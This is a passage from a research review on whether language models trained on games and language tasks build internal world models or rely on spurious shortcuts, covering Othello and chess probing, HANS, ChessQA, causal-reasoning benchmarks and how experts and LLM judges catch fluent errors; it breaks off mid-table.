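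*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the experiment to chess. Earlier attempts to edit the board of an Othello model trained on human games had worked poorly, and Karvonen suspected a lack of data. He trained a model with 50 million parameters to predict 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess, one character at a time. To test its internal board, he chose a piece that the model was about to move, deleted it from the activations, and left the written moves unchanged.

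| | Othello-GPT | Chess model |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 20 million, random moves | 16 million, human players |
| Legal moves | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Squares the probe got right | 98.3% (nonlinear probe) | 99.6% (linear probe) |
| Same, with random parameters | about 74% | 74.7% |
| Fit with the altered board, without the edit | 2.68 errors per position | 40.5% legal moves |
| Fit with the altered board, with the edit | 0.12 errors per position | 92.0% legal moves |

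For Othello, an error is an illegal move that the model included among the legal ones or a legal move that it left out. Li and colleagues also edited 1,000 positions into ones that cannot arise in legal play, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have learned its responses to these positions from games, so this is good evidence that it was using the information the researchers had changed.

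Linear probes of Othello-GPT initially misjudged at least 20% of squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting worry that the nonlinear probe, not the model, had computed the board. Later work showed that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that linear probes reach 99% accuracy when trained to predict this. Its baseline is a board on which discs never change colour, which a probe could reconstruct without following the captures. The linear probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

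In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. One was BART, the model behind the 2022 chess commentary system, so a network of that kind can apparently learn a board. But this similarity doesn't show much about how a model uses the features. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on variants of the game and found that researchers could edit the board of one variant about as accurately with another variant's probe as with its own, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar.

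The chess evidence is less clear-cut than the table suggests. After Karvonen's edit, 8% of the moves were still illegal, and in one of his examples, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns less distinct. At 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would have at least one wrong square if the errors were independent, and one wrong square can turn a fork into something else.

Karvonen also found that the model estimates how strong the players are, which helps it predict their moves. When games began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a "high skill" direction to the model's activations raised the rate to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random openings look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. This makes sense for predicting human games, but the quality of the opening is a spurious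 pattern for anyone who wants good moves. The model could play better than it did, so a bad answer does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) concludes that a chess model's internal board has a limited causal link to the moves the model predicts. The study searched for sequences that lead chess models to predict illegal moves. It compared two gradients, one for changing the activations to alter the board that a probe decodes from them, and one for changing them to alter the predicted move. The gradients were almost at right angles, so a small change that alters the board would hardly affect the move, and vice versa. The decoded board also matched the real position better than the model's predictions did.

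This need not contradict Karvonen's result. The study measured the gradients at the activations that feed the model's output step, whereas Karvonen's board probes performed best in the middle to late layers. A model could use the board in those layers to work out its moves and carry an unused copy to the last layer. Still, probing only the last layer can mislead, because a model can represent the board correctly there and make an illegal move.

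### The evidence for local rules

Whether a model has an internal board is a separate question from how it computes that board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report that Karvonen co-wrote, examined individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations. One neuron followed this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule did not carry over to other parts of the board, although the game works the same way everywhere.

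The rule is also sometimes wrong, since the discs on B4 and C4 may belong to the player about to move. Other neurons then corrected the error in later layers. The researchers found similar local detail in how the model chose moves. Of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal in Othello, 75.2% fell into groups that individual neurons in three of the eight layers detected almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is useful because corner squares are rarely playable early in a game.

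The researchers could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact method. When they switched off pattern neurons in the layers that promote legal moves, the probability of the relevant move fell by an average of only 1.5%. Such small effects are consistent with many overlapping rules, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

Commenters on the report argued that local rules may be close to the best a network like Othello-GPT can do. A person following a game updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. By the time it has computed the board after move 20, it is too late to use that board as the starting point for move 21. It has to reconstruct each board from partial results, and using rules that are usually right is one way to do so.

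The two accounts are therefore partly compatible. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board to predict moves, while the neurons suggest that it builds this record from local rules. How often the rules fail matters most to a user. Othello-GPT learned from 20 million random games and rarely makes an illegal move, but a model trained on less varied data may lack the rules that correct the others.

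### Tests that go beyond the next move

A model can predict legal moves while encoding little information about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

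Two proposed tests use longer continuations. Let s₁ and s₂ be two sequences of moves, and let L(s) be the set of continuations that a model accepts after s.

- **Compression:** if s₁ and s₂ lead to the same position, L(s₁) and L(s₂) should be identical.
- **Distinction:** if they lead to different positions, L(s₁) and L(s₂) should differ in the same way as the truly legal continuations.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on games between experts. They also replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves, which they call detours, and counted how many games the model finished without an illegal move.

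| Training games | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 1% random detours | Legal games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The model in the second row provided the main evidence for an internal board, and it passes both tests almost perfectly. The expert version fails badly. Vafa and colleagues say the usual tests did not reveal this difference, but Li and colleagues had found some signs of it. Their best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares in the expert version and 1.7% in the other.

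The compression test gives no credit if, in even one of 30 sampled continuations, every move has a probability above 1% after one sequence but some move falls below 1% after the other. A model could therefore score zero while still tracking some of the board. The detour results are more informative, because the model makes illegal moves soon after a game departs from expert play. But the expert version was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the random version, so the table does not separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount.

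Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. One model found the shortest path for 97% of new trips, yet the street map implied by its routes contained streets that could not exist, and it often failed after a detour. They also tested general language models with seating puzzles. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model treats different sets of clues the same way when they allow the same seatings. It often accepted a further statement after one such set and rejected it after another.

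Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained model carries over to a new task. They fine-tuned Othello models on small sets of positions, with each board randomly labeled 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, and an identical network without pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer scored 0.62 for treating different boards differently, while the network without pretraining scored 0.84. Learning to predict moves apparently had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board in new tasks.

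The researchers suggest that the models keep only as much information about the board as they need to predict legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. A commentary model could keep even less, because learning to predict comments does little to make it distinguish positions that are usually described in the same words.

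This evidence is also limited because these Othello models may have learned the game less well than Othello-GPT. Their preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. Random labels also test what a model learns easily from 100 examples, rather than whether it has the board available. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a set of 10 million chess games, tests this more directly by training models to report the board and scoring their reports.

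Networks can also learn more than local rules about the current position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess engine Leela represents its best future moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input and has to play well, while a commentary model only has to predict what people write.

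### A small model that solves chess puzzles

If a model can do well by matching patterns, a high puzzle score is weak evidence that it understands chess. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, makes this argument with KinGPT, a language model of 25 million parameters trained only on pairs of a position and its best move. There are three versions:

- **Woodpecker** learned from 13,341,057 puzzle positions from Lichess.
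- **Beaver** learned from 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself.
- **Chimera** learned from both collections.

Tang tested them on 300 puzzles that end in checkmate within one, two or three moves. The puzzles contain 600 positions in which the model has to find a winning move, and none of them appeared among the training puzzles. For comparison, Tang also tested ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters, and RedPajama, the general language model from which ChessGPT was made.

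In some tests, the models had up to ten tries. In others, a chess program, which Tang calls a verifier, also checked each try. If the move was illegal, the program flagged it and listed the legal moves. If the move was legal but did not bring checkmate closer, the program flagged that and listed the alternatives.

| Model | Tries per position | Winning move found | Legal move found |
|---|---|---|---|
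| KinGPT-Chimera | 1 | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 1 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 1 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 1 | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 10 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 10 with verifier | 33.8% | 98.3% |
| RedPajama | 1 | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| RedPajama | 10 | 2.0% | 50.8% |
| RedPajama | 10 with verifier | 21.2% | 95.3% |

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT can only suggest moves, yet it beats a model more than 100 times its size. It found the right first move in 65.0% of puzzles about forks, compared with 38.9% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons in words. For discovered attacks, the figures were 60.3% and 45.3%. The margins of error overlap for both themes, and the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

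The results show that a puzzle score is poor evidence of broad understanding, but they don't reveal how KinGPT finds its moves. A model that had learned what checkmate is would score well on new puzzles, but so would one that matched each puzzle to similar ones in its training data. Tang removed identical positions from that data, but a position that differs by one irrelevant pawn could have stayed in. The comparison with ChessGPT also favours KinGPT, which trained on millions of examples of the task being tested.

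Beaver's failure looks like stronger evidence. Pieces move the same way in puzzles and in games, so a model that had learned the rules from games should make legal moves in puzzles, and Beaver usually did not. But Woodpecker trained on 244 times as many positions. Beaver also went through its positions thousands of times, since its 25 billion characters of training text work out to more than 450,000 per position, and that much repetition makes a network likely to memorise. Tang treats the kind of position as a dominant factor, but the amount of data could explain the gap just as well. Karvonen's chess model, which trained on millions of human games, made almost only legal moves in games of the kind it had learned from, so a model can learn to make legal moves from games if it has enough of them.

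Training two more versions of KinGPT, one on 54,681 puzzles and the other on 13 million engine positions, would help separate these explanations. If the small puzzle version also failed, Beaver's problem was probably the amount of data. If the large engine version still failed on puzzles, the model would depend heavily on its training distribution. Even that would not settle whether it matches patterns, which one could test by altering solved puzzles slightly, for instance by adding a piece that can capture the checkmating queen, and checking whether the model still outputs the same move.

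The verifier results are weaker evidence about the language model than they seem. RedPajama scored 1.2% with one try, 2.0% with ten tries and no feedback, and 21.2% with ten tries and feedback, so nearly all of the gain came from the feedback. That feedback included lists of legal moves, which contain 50 and 32 moves in the two examples Tang prints. If only one move wins, a program that picked nine different moves at random would find it 18% of the time from the first list and 28% from the second. RedPajama's 21.2% is in the same range, so the model may have done little more than try moves from the list.

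ChessGPT did worse with the verifier than with ten unaided tries. Tang suggests that a verifier helps less when a model has already learned some chess. The feedback may also have confused ChessGPT, since the unaided tries counted as a success if any one of them was right. In practice, someone would still need a chess engine to pick out the right move. The verifier is still useful because it stops wrong moves from reaching the user, but it does this whether or not the model understands the position.

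### What each side would expect behind the word "fork"

If a commentary model holds the concept of a fork, its activations should record which piece makes each new attack, and its use of the word "fork" should depend on whether two of those attacks come from the same piece. This should hold for a knight or a queen, anywhere on the board.

If the model relies on local rules, its activations should contain many narrower detectors. One might respond to a knight on c7 with the black king on e8 and a rook on a8, a common fork. Another might respond to any check that comes with a second attack. This second detector would identify many forks correctly, but unless another rule corrected it, it would also respond to the discovered check that Lee and colleagues' model called a fork. On this account, the model made the error because a useful rule lacked a correction, much as the A4 rule in Othello-GPT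 would cause errors without the neurons that correct it.

A probe could find the attackers' names in both cases. The test of where that model placed the pieces does not help either, because it measured only the model's output. The measurement that would separate the two accounts is an edit that changes the attacker and keeps the number of attacks constant:

1. Take positions in which one piece newly attacks two targets and the model gives "fork" a high probability.
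2. Change the activations so that the probe assigns one of the two attacks to a different piece, and record the new probability of "fork".
3. In a separate run, remove one attack altogether and record the probability again.
4. As a control, make random changes of the same size, because edits can disturb more than their target.

If the model uses the concept, the first edit should lower the probability of "fork" about as much as the second. If it counts attacks, only the second edit should matter. If it uses local rules, the result should vary with the piece and the squares. To test for this, the researchers should find the edit using knight forks on one side of the board and then try it on queen forks on the other. The edit is necessary because retraining only the last layer could show that the attackers' identities are available to the model, but not whether the model uses them when it writes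 "fork".

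## Whether larger models outgrow spurious patterns

Language models have improved a great deal since Lee and colleagues' 2022 chess model. Optimists expect errors like the false fork to disappear as models grow. Their best evidence comes from HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut. BERT failed it almost completely in 2019, and GPT-4 did well on it in 2024.

### From BERT to GPT-4 on HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated the sentence pairs in HANS from templates. In one pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." The hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

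Half of the test's 30,000 pairs are counterexamples. In some, the hypothesis uses only scattered words from the premise, as in the example above. In others, it repeats an unbroken run of words, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In a third kind, it repeats a whole clause, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but it labeled almost every HANS pair "entailment". It mislabeled every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places, although other research suggested that BERT can tell subjects from objects. Crowd workers who had passed a simple attention check did about as well on the counterexamples (77% correct) as on the entailed pairs (75%).

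McCoy and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, which made it about 8% larger. But when they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT sometimes failed on those types. It scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, possibly because it had learned a new shortcut from the added pairs, that passive sentences never entail the hypothesis.

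In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on HANS pairs without fine-tuning them. The table shows their results for prompts without examples. The BERT figures are averages over the sentence types in the 2019 study.

| Model | Scattered words, entailed | Scattered words, not entailed | Run of words, not entailed | Whole clause, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
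| BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 95% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 40% | 46% | 25% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99% | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 96% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |

GPT-4 got all the scattered-word counterexamples right and still recognised nearly all the entailed pairs, so it wasn't just answering "no" more often. Mistral 7B may have been doing that to some extent, since it rejected almost half of the entailed pairs.

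Size alone does not explain the improvement. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did much worse than the 7-billion version on two of the three kinds of counterexample. When the prompt included three solved examples from MultiNLI, the 70-billion version answered "entailment" almost every time and scored between 2% and 4% on counterexamples, while the 7-billion version scored between 33% and 75%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, whether or not the prompt includes examples. Their Llama 2 results support this for prompts with examples, but without examples the 70-billion version did at least as well on counterexamples as the 7-billion version.

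The comparison between BERT and GPT-4 also has a weakness, because BERT had just been fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut usually works, while GPT-4 may have seen HANS itself, which has been public since 2019. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) offers fairer evidence for the optimists. It fine-tuned its models on standard datasets, tested them on pairs with high word overlap, and found that larger models and longer training improved generalization.

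Small models still fail these tests. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google, where guessing would give 50%. In *UNMASK*, BERT with standard training scored 9.5% on the scattered-word counterexamples. Training it to counter the shortcuts the paper's method had found raised the score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs.

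A more recent study of syllogisms supports the optimists. A syllogism can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd, so believability is a spurious pattern for anyone judging validity. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured how often each model's answers matched each property. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, matched validity 99.5% of the time and believability 51.6%, about what one would expect if it ignored believability. Two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters matched believability more often than validity. But Llama 3.3 70B, more than three times the size of GPT-OSS-20B, matched validity only 3.5 percentage points more often than believability. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

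### Three claims behind "larger models do better"

A higher score can mean that a model makes fewer errors of every kind, that it relies less on a spurious pattern, or that the test contains fewer counterexamples. Let c be the share of counterexamples among the cases, r the model's error rate on them, and s its error rate on all other cases. The overall error rate is then

e = c · r + (1 − c) · s.

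The first claim is about e, the second about the gap between r and s, and the third about c. The table applies the formula to an invented chess model that labels positions with two new attacks. The counterexamples are discovered attacks.

| Change | c | r | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 100% | 10% | 19% |
| Fewer errors on forks | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| No reliance on the number of attacks | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
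| Fewer discovered attacks in the test | 1% | 100% | 10% | 10.9% |

Each change cuts the overall error rate by nearly half, but only one of them helps with discovered attacks. Researchers can use HANS to tell the three claims apart because it gives r and s separately and fixes c at one half, whereas most tests give only e.

### Forks and pins in ChessQA

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 language models on 3,500 chess questions. The questions cover the rules, recurring patterns, short tactics, evaluating positions, and choosing the best comment on a move. The section on patterns includes forks, pins and discovered checks. For a fork, the model has to name both the attacking piece and its targets, so counting new attacks is not enough to answer correctly.

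The table gives overall accuracy. "With reasoning" means that the model could write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | – |

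Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, which Wen and colleagues take as evidence that scale helps. In some cases, reasoning helped more than size. It raised GPT-5's score by 35 points, and the average gain across the models tested with and without it was 14.7 points. GPT-5 with reasoning answered 97% of the questions about rules correctly but only 40% of those about evaluating a position, where guessing would give 20%. These models are from 2025, and their successors probably do better.

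The scores support the claim that larger models make fewer errors, but they are weak evidence about whether those models use shortcuts. Wen and colleagues examined GPT-5's wrong answers and found that it sometimes misplaced a knight or invented a piece. Adding a list of the pieces to the prompt improved accuracy considerably, so many mistakes came from misreading the chess notation. Scoring is also strict, since a model that finds two of three forks gets no credit. A test of whether a model relies on the number of attacks would need equal numbers of forks and discovered attacks, as in the invented example.

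### When sentence structure stands in for the subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created a spurious pattern and tested whether it affected larger models less. They call a sentence's sequence of parts of speech its syntactic template. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions in the training data usually have this template, a model may learn to associate the template with geography and rely less on the words.

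Shaib and colleagues give the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same structure as a question asking which country Paris is in. They report that a model still answered "France". A model that understood the words would not treat them as a request for a country.

For the main experiment, they took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each type of fact its own sentence structure, so that structure and subject area always coincided. They fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 such sentences. They then tested the models on the original sentences and on four altered versions:

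- **Synonyms** keep the structure and the meaning.
- **Antonyms** keep the structure but reverse or break the meaning.
- **Nonsense** keeps the structure but uses random words.
- **Paraphrases** keep the meaning but change the structure.

They ran each test with the structure that belonged to the subject area and with one from another area. The table shows the share of correct completions for the versions of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions.

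| Model and structure | Original | Synonyms | Antonyms | Nonsense | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, same area | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, other area | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, same area | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, other area | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, same area | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, other area | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

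With the original wording, accuracy fell by 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 when the structure came from another area, so the largest model did no better than the smallest. Size helped with paraphrases in the same area, where accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.84. But the largest model's accuracy on paraphrases fell from 0.84 to 0.50 when the wording came from another area, a larger drop than the smallest model's. A developer who tested only same-area paraphrases would miss this drop and conclude that the larger model had learned the task much better.

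The Paris example is unusual, as the nonsense column shows. The fine-tuned models rarely gave the expected answer to nonsense, and the largest did so least often. The high scores for antonyms are better evidence that the models neglected meaning, because the models gave the same answers even though the antonyms had changed what the sentences meant.

The design of the training sentences makes the drops hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid revealing the subject. The words therefore did not indicate whether the answer should be a country or, say, a genre, and the structure was one of the few clues available. When a sentence about a country has the structure used for genres, the country is not obviously still the right answer. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes learn to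 use structure as a clue, but not that they would rely on it over words that make the expected kind of answer clear.

A second experiment tested models as their developers had released them. On a task that classifies the sentiment of tweets, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o when the prompt used another area's structure. For Llama 4 Maverick, it stayed at 0.33. The method partly explains these drops. Shaib and colleagues counted a structure as belonging to the area if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as another area's if it did not. A prompt that was difficult for any reason would be counted as having another area's structure, and would probably remain difficult after a synonym replaced one of its words.

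Shaib and colleagues say they do not know whether GPT-4o or Llama 4 were trained on the dataset they took the sentence structures from, so their conclusions about those models are speculative. They also did not test reasoning models, which made the largest gains in ChessQA. They report that reliance on sentence structure can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Altered questions in medicine and mathematics

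If a model answers a medical exam question by matching the symptoms to a familiar diagnosis, removing that diagnosis from the options should make it less accurate. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions that still made sense after the change. All six models scored lower, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

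The change also makes the questions harder, because a candidate has to rule out all the other options instead of just finding the best one. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis, and a less likely one can look acceptable once the best one is removed. Physicians' scores on both versions would help separate this difficulty from reliance on familiar answers. The smaller drops in score are also uncertain because there were only 68 questions.

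A similar argument about mathematics began in 2024 with *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. They turned grade-school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Critics objected that many drops were small enough to be due to chance and that some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

In a part of the study that is harder to dismiss, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to math problems. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The spurious pattern is that numbers in a word problem usually belong in the calculation. Accuracy fell by up to about 65 percentage points for small models and by about 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. These models are now two years old, and the results don't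 show how much of o1-preview's smaller drop came from better reasoning and how much from general skill.

Models may also score lower on new versions of old problems because they memorised the originals. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hugh Zhang and others in which models scored higher on a public mathematics test than on an equivalent unpublished one. A model that remembers a problem can answer it without a shortcut, so researchers studying shortcuts have to use questions the model cannot have seen.

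### Causal questions that a simple program can answer

Testing models on newly generated questions can help rule out memorised answers. CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables affect which (the causal graph), gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. On nearly 10,000 new CLadder questions, Clarke and colleagues measured accuracy of 55.5% for GPT-3.5, 71.0% for GPT-4 and 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Some of this improvement could come from models learning the program's patterns, which new questions can still share.

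In many questions about the effect of an action, the right answer follows from which of the first two probabilities is larger and whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This shortcut ignores the causal graph, which is supposed to determine the calculation. In one type of question, the answer is always no when the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always yes when it asks whether one thing does not affect another.

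Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length, certain phrases and the order of the probabilities. It scored 86.8%, so a similar score does not show that a language model can reason about causes.

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which the researchers consider a sign that the models were learning surface features. This is plausible but not conclusive, since the models would also improve at similar rates if even the 3-billion-parameter model could learn the task properly.

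When the researchers then removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues argue that a model that reasons correctly should do no better than chance on such questions, but this goes too far when only one number is missing. If a question gives a 90% chance of recovery with a treatment and omits the chance without it, "the treatment helps" is a sensible guess. A model may also be able to infer the graph from the story. Still, the small effect of removing the graph undermines the claim that a high score demonstrates formal causal reasoning.

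Individual words sometimes affected the answer more than the graph did. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but got it wrong nearly every time when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on an almost identical question about different variables.

Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data, but some of their results do not fit this explanation well. Questions whose answer depends only on the phrasing should be the easiest for a model that has learned the patterns. The random forest got all of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 69.7% on them, far below its overall score of 93.5%.

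CounterBench, a separate test that asks similar questions with abstract variable names, also produced puzzling results. Random guessing would get half of the answers right.

| Model | Accuracy on CounterBench |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 49–52% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned on CLadder | 59.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned on CLadder | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on CLadder | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuned on CLadder | 71.5% |
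| Random forest | 79.1% |

Success on CLadder did generalise to some extent, although Clarke and colleagues present the first row as evidence that it does not. The four models they fine-tuned on CLadder had all scored about 50% on CounterBench beforehand, and all improved. The larger ones gained more, as an optimist about scale would expect. These gains aren't good evidence of reasoning, because the random forest, using surface features alone, did better than any of the four. The leading models may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as the instruction to answer in one word.

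The study is also relevant to the success of Gui and Ji's small models, because Clarke and colleagues include that work among papers that draw strong conclusions from CLadder. Comparing those models with a random forest trained on the same 100 examples would show how much of their success could come from surface patterns.

### More text and rarer counterexamples

Larger models usually train on more text, which could help them outgrow spurious patterns by giving them more counterexamples to learn from, even if the share of counterexamples stays the same. Tu and colleagues found that about one in 540 pairs in MultiNLI was a counterexample to the overlap shortcut. At that rate, a million pairs would contain about 1,850 counterexamples and a billion pairs about 1.85 million. A very large model may also memorise them, however, as in Sagawa and colleagues' work on minority groups.

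Once people use the model, rarer errors are harder to notice. In the invented chess example, discovered attacks account for about half of the original model's errors and forks account for the rest. When the model stops making errors on forks, users see about half as many mistakes and have more reason to trust its next comment, but it is still wrong about every discovered attack. If discovered attacks also become ten times rarer, the model is right 99% of the time, and a test of 100 random positions has a 37% chance of including none that it gets wrong.

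## How experts, model judges and software catch the errors

People who ask a language model for a chess lesson or a diet plan are often the least able to check the answer. Experts, other language models and software that computes the facts can check it for them. Studies in chess and medicine have measured how many errors these checks miss.

### Why fluent errors get through

A reader has to take two steps to reject "This check forks the king and the bishop": know that a fork needs a single attacker, then work out which piece attacks the king and which attacks the bishop. A beginner who skips either step sees a check, two threatened pieces and a real chess term. The online judges of the 2022 system had passed a short checkmate test, but even they showed no clear preference for its descriptions of moves over those of a model with no knowledge of the game.

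Standard automatic scores are no better at detecting such errors. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that a text shares with one written by a person. If the human comment is "This check attacks the king and the bishop", the false comment shares seven of its eight words with it. A true comment that explains the move better, "Black's bishop guards g2, so White cannot escape mate", shares only one of its nine words.

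Kim and colleagues compared these scores with the verdicts of the five players who judged their commentary system. The correlation with correctness was between 0.04 and 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with completeness was negative, probably because the human comments were short and left a lot out.

Experts check whether the content is right and consider what a reader might do with it. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert compared pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in their field and explained their choices. One dietitian rejected a misleading statement that carbohydrates raise a certain risk, because carbohydrates alone do not necessarily do so. A psychologist called another answer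 harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of nonspecific symptoms. Those symptoms may often accompany the condition but do not establish it, and nothing in the answer's wording would alert a lay reader to the error.

### Language models as judges

Expert review is slow, so developers often ask a language model to grade texts instead. Kim and colleagues built a judge of this kind for chess, called GCC-Eval. A GPT model receives a comment, a human player's comment on the same move and a chess engine's analysis. It grades the comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The final score on each weights every grade s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

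score = Σ s · p(s).

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a grade of 4 and 0.4 to a grade of 5, the score is 4.4.

These scores matched the players' ratings better than BLEU and ROUGE did, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.56, but GCC-Eval does not grade correctness and may overrate text from models like itself. The players rated comments from gameknot.com slightly more relevant than GPT-4o's (0.52 against 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1), while GCC-Eval rated GPT-4o's much higher (0.79 against 0.51). The judge may have given polished writing higher scores, or misread the positions in the same way as GPT-4o.

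Szymanski and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts in dietetics and mental health. GPT-4 and the experts saw the same pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers repeated the test with lay readers and with a prompt that told GPT-4 to act as an expert. The table shows how often two reviewers preferred the same answer, which would happen half the time if they chose at random.

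| Reviewers | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
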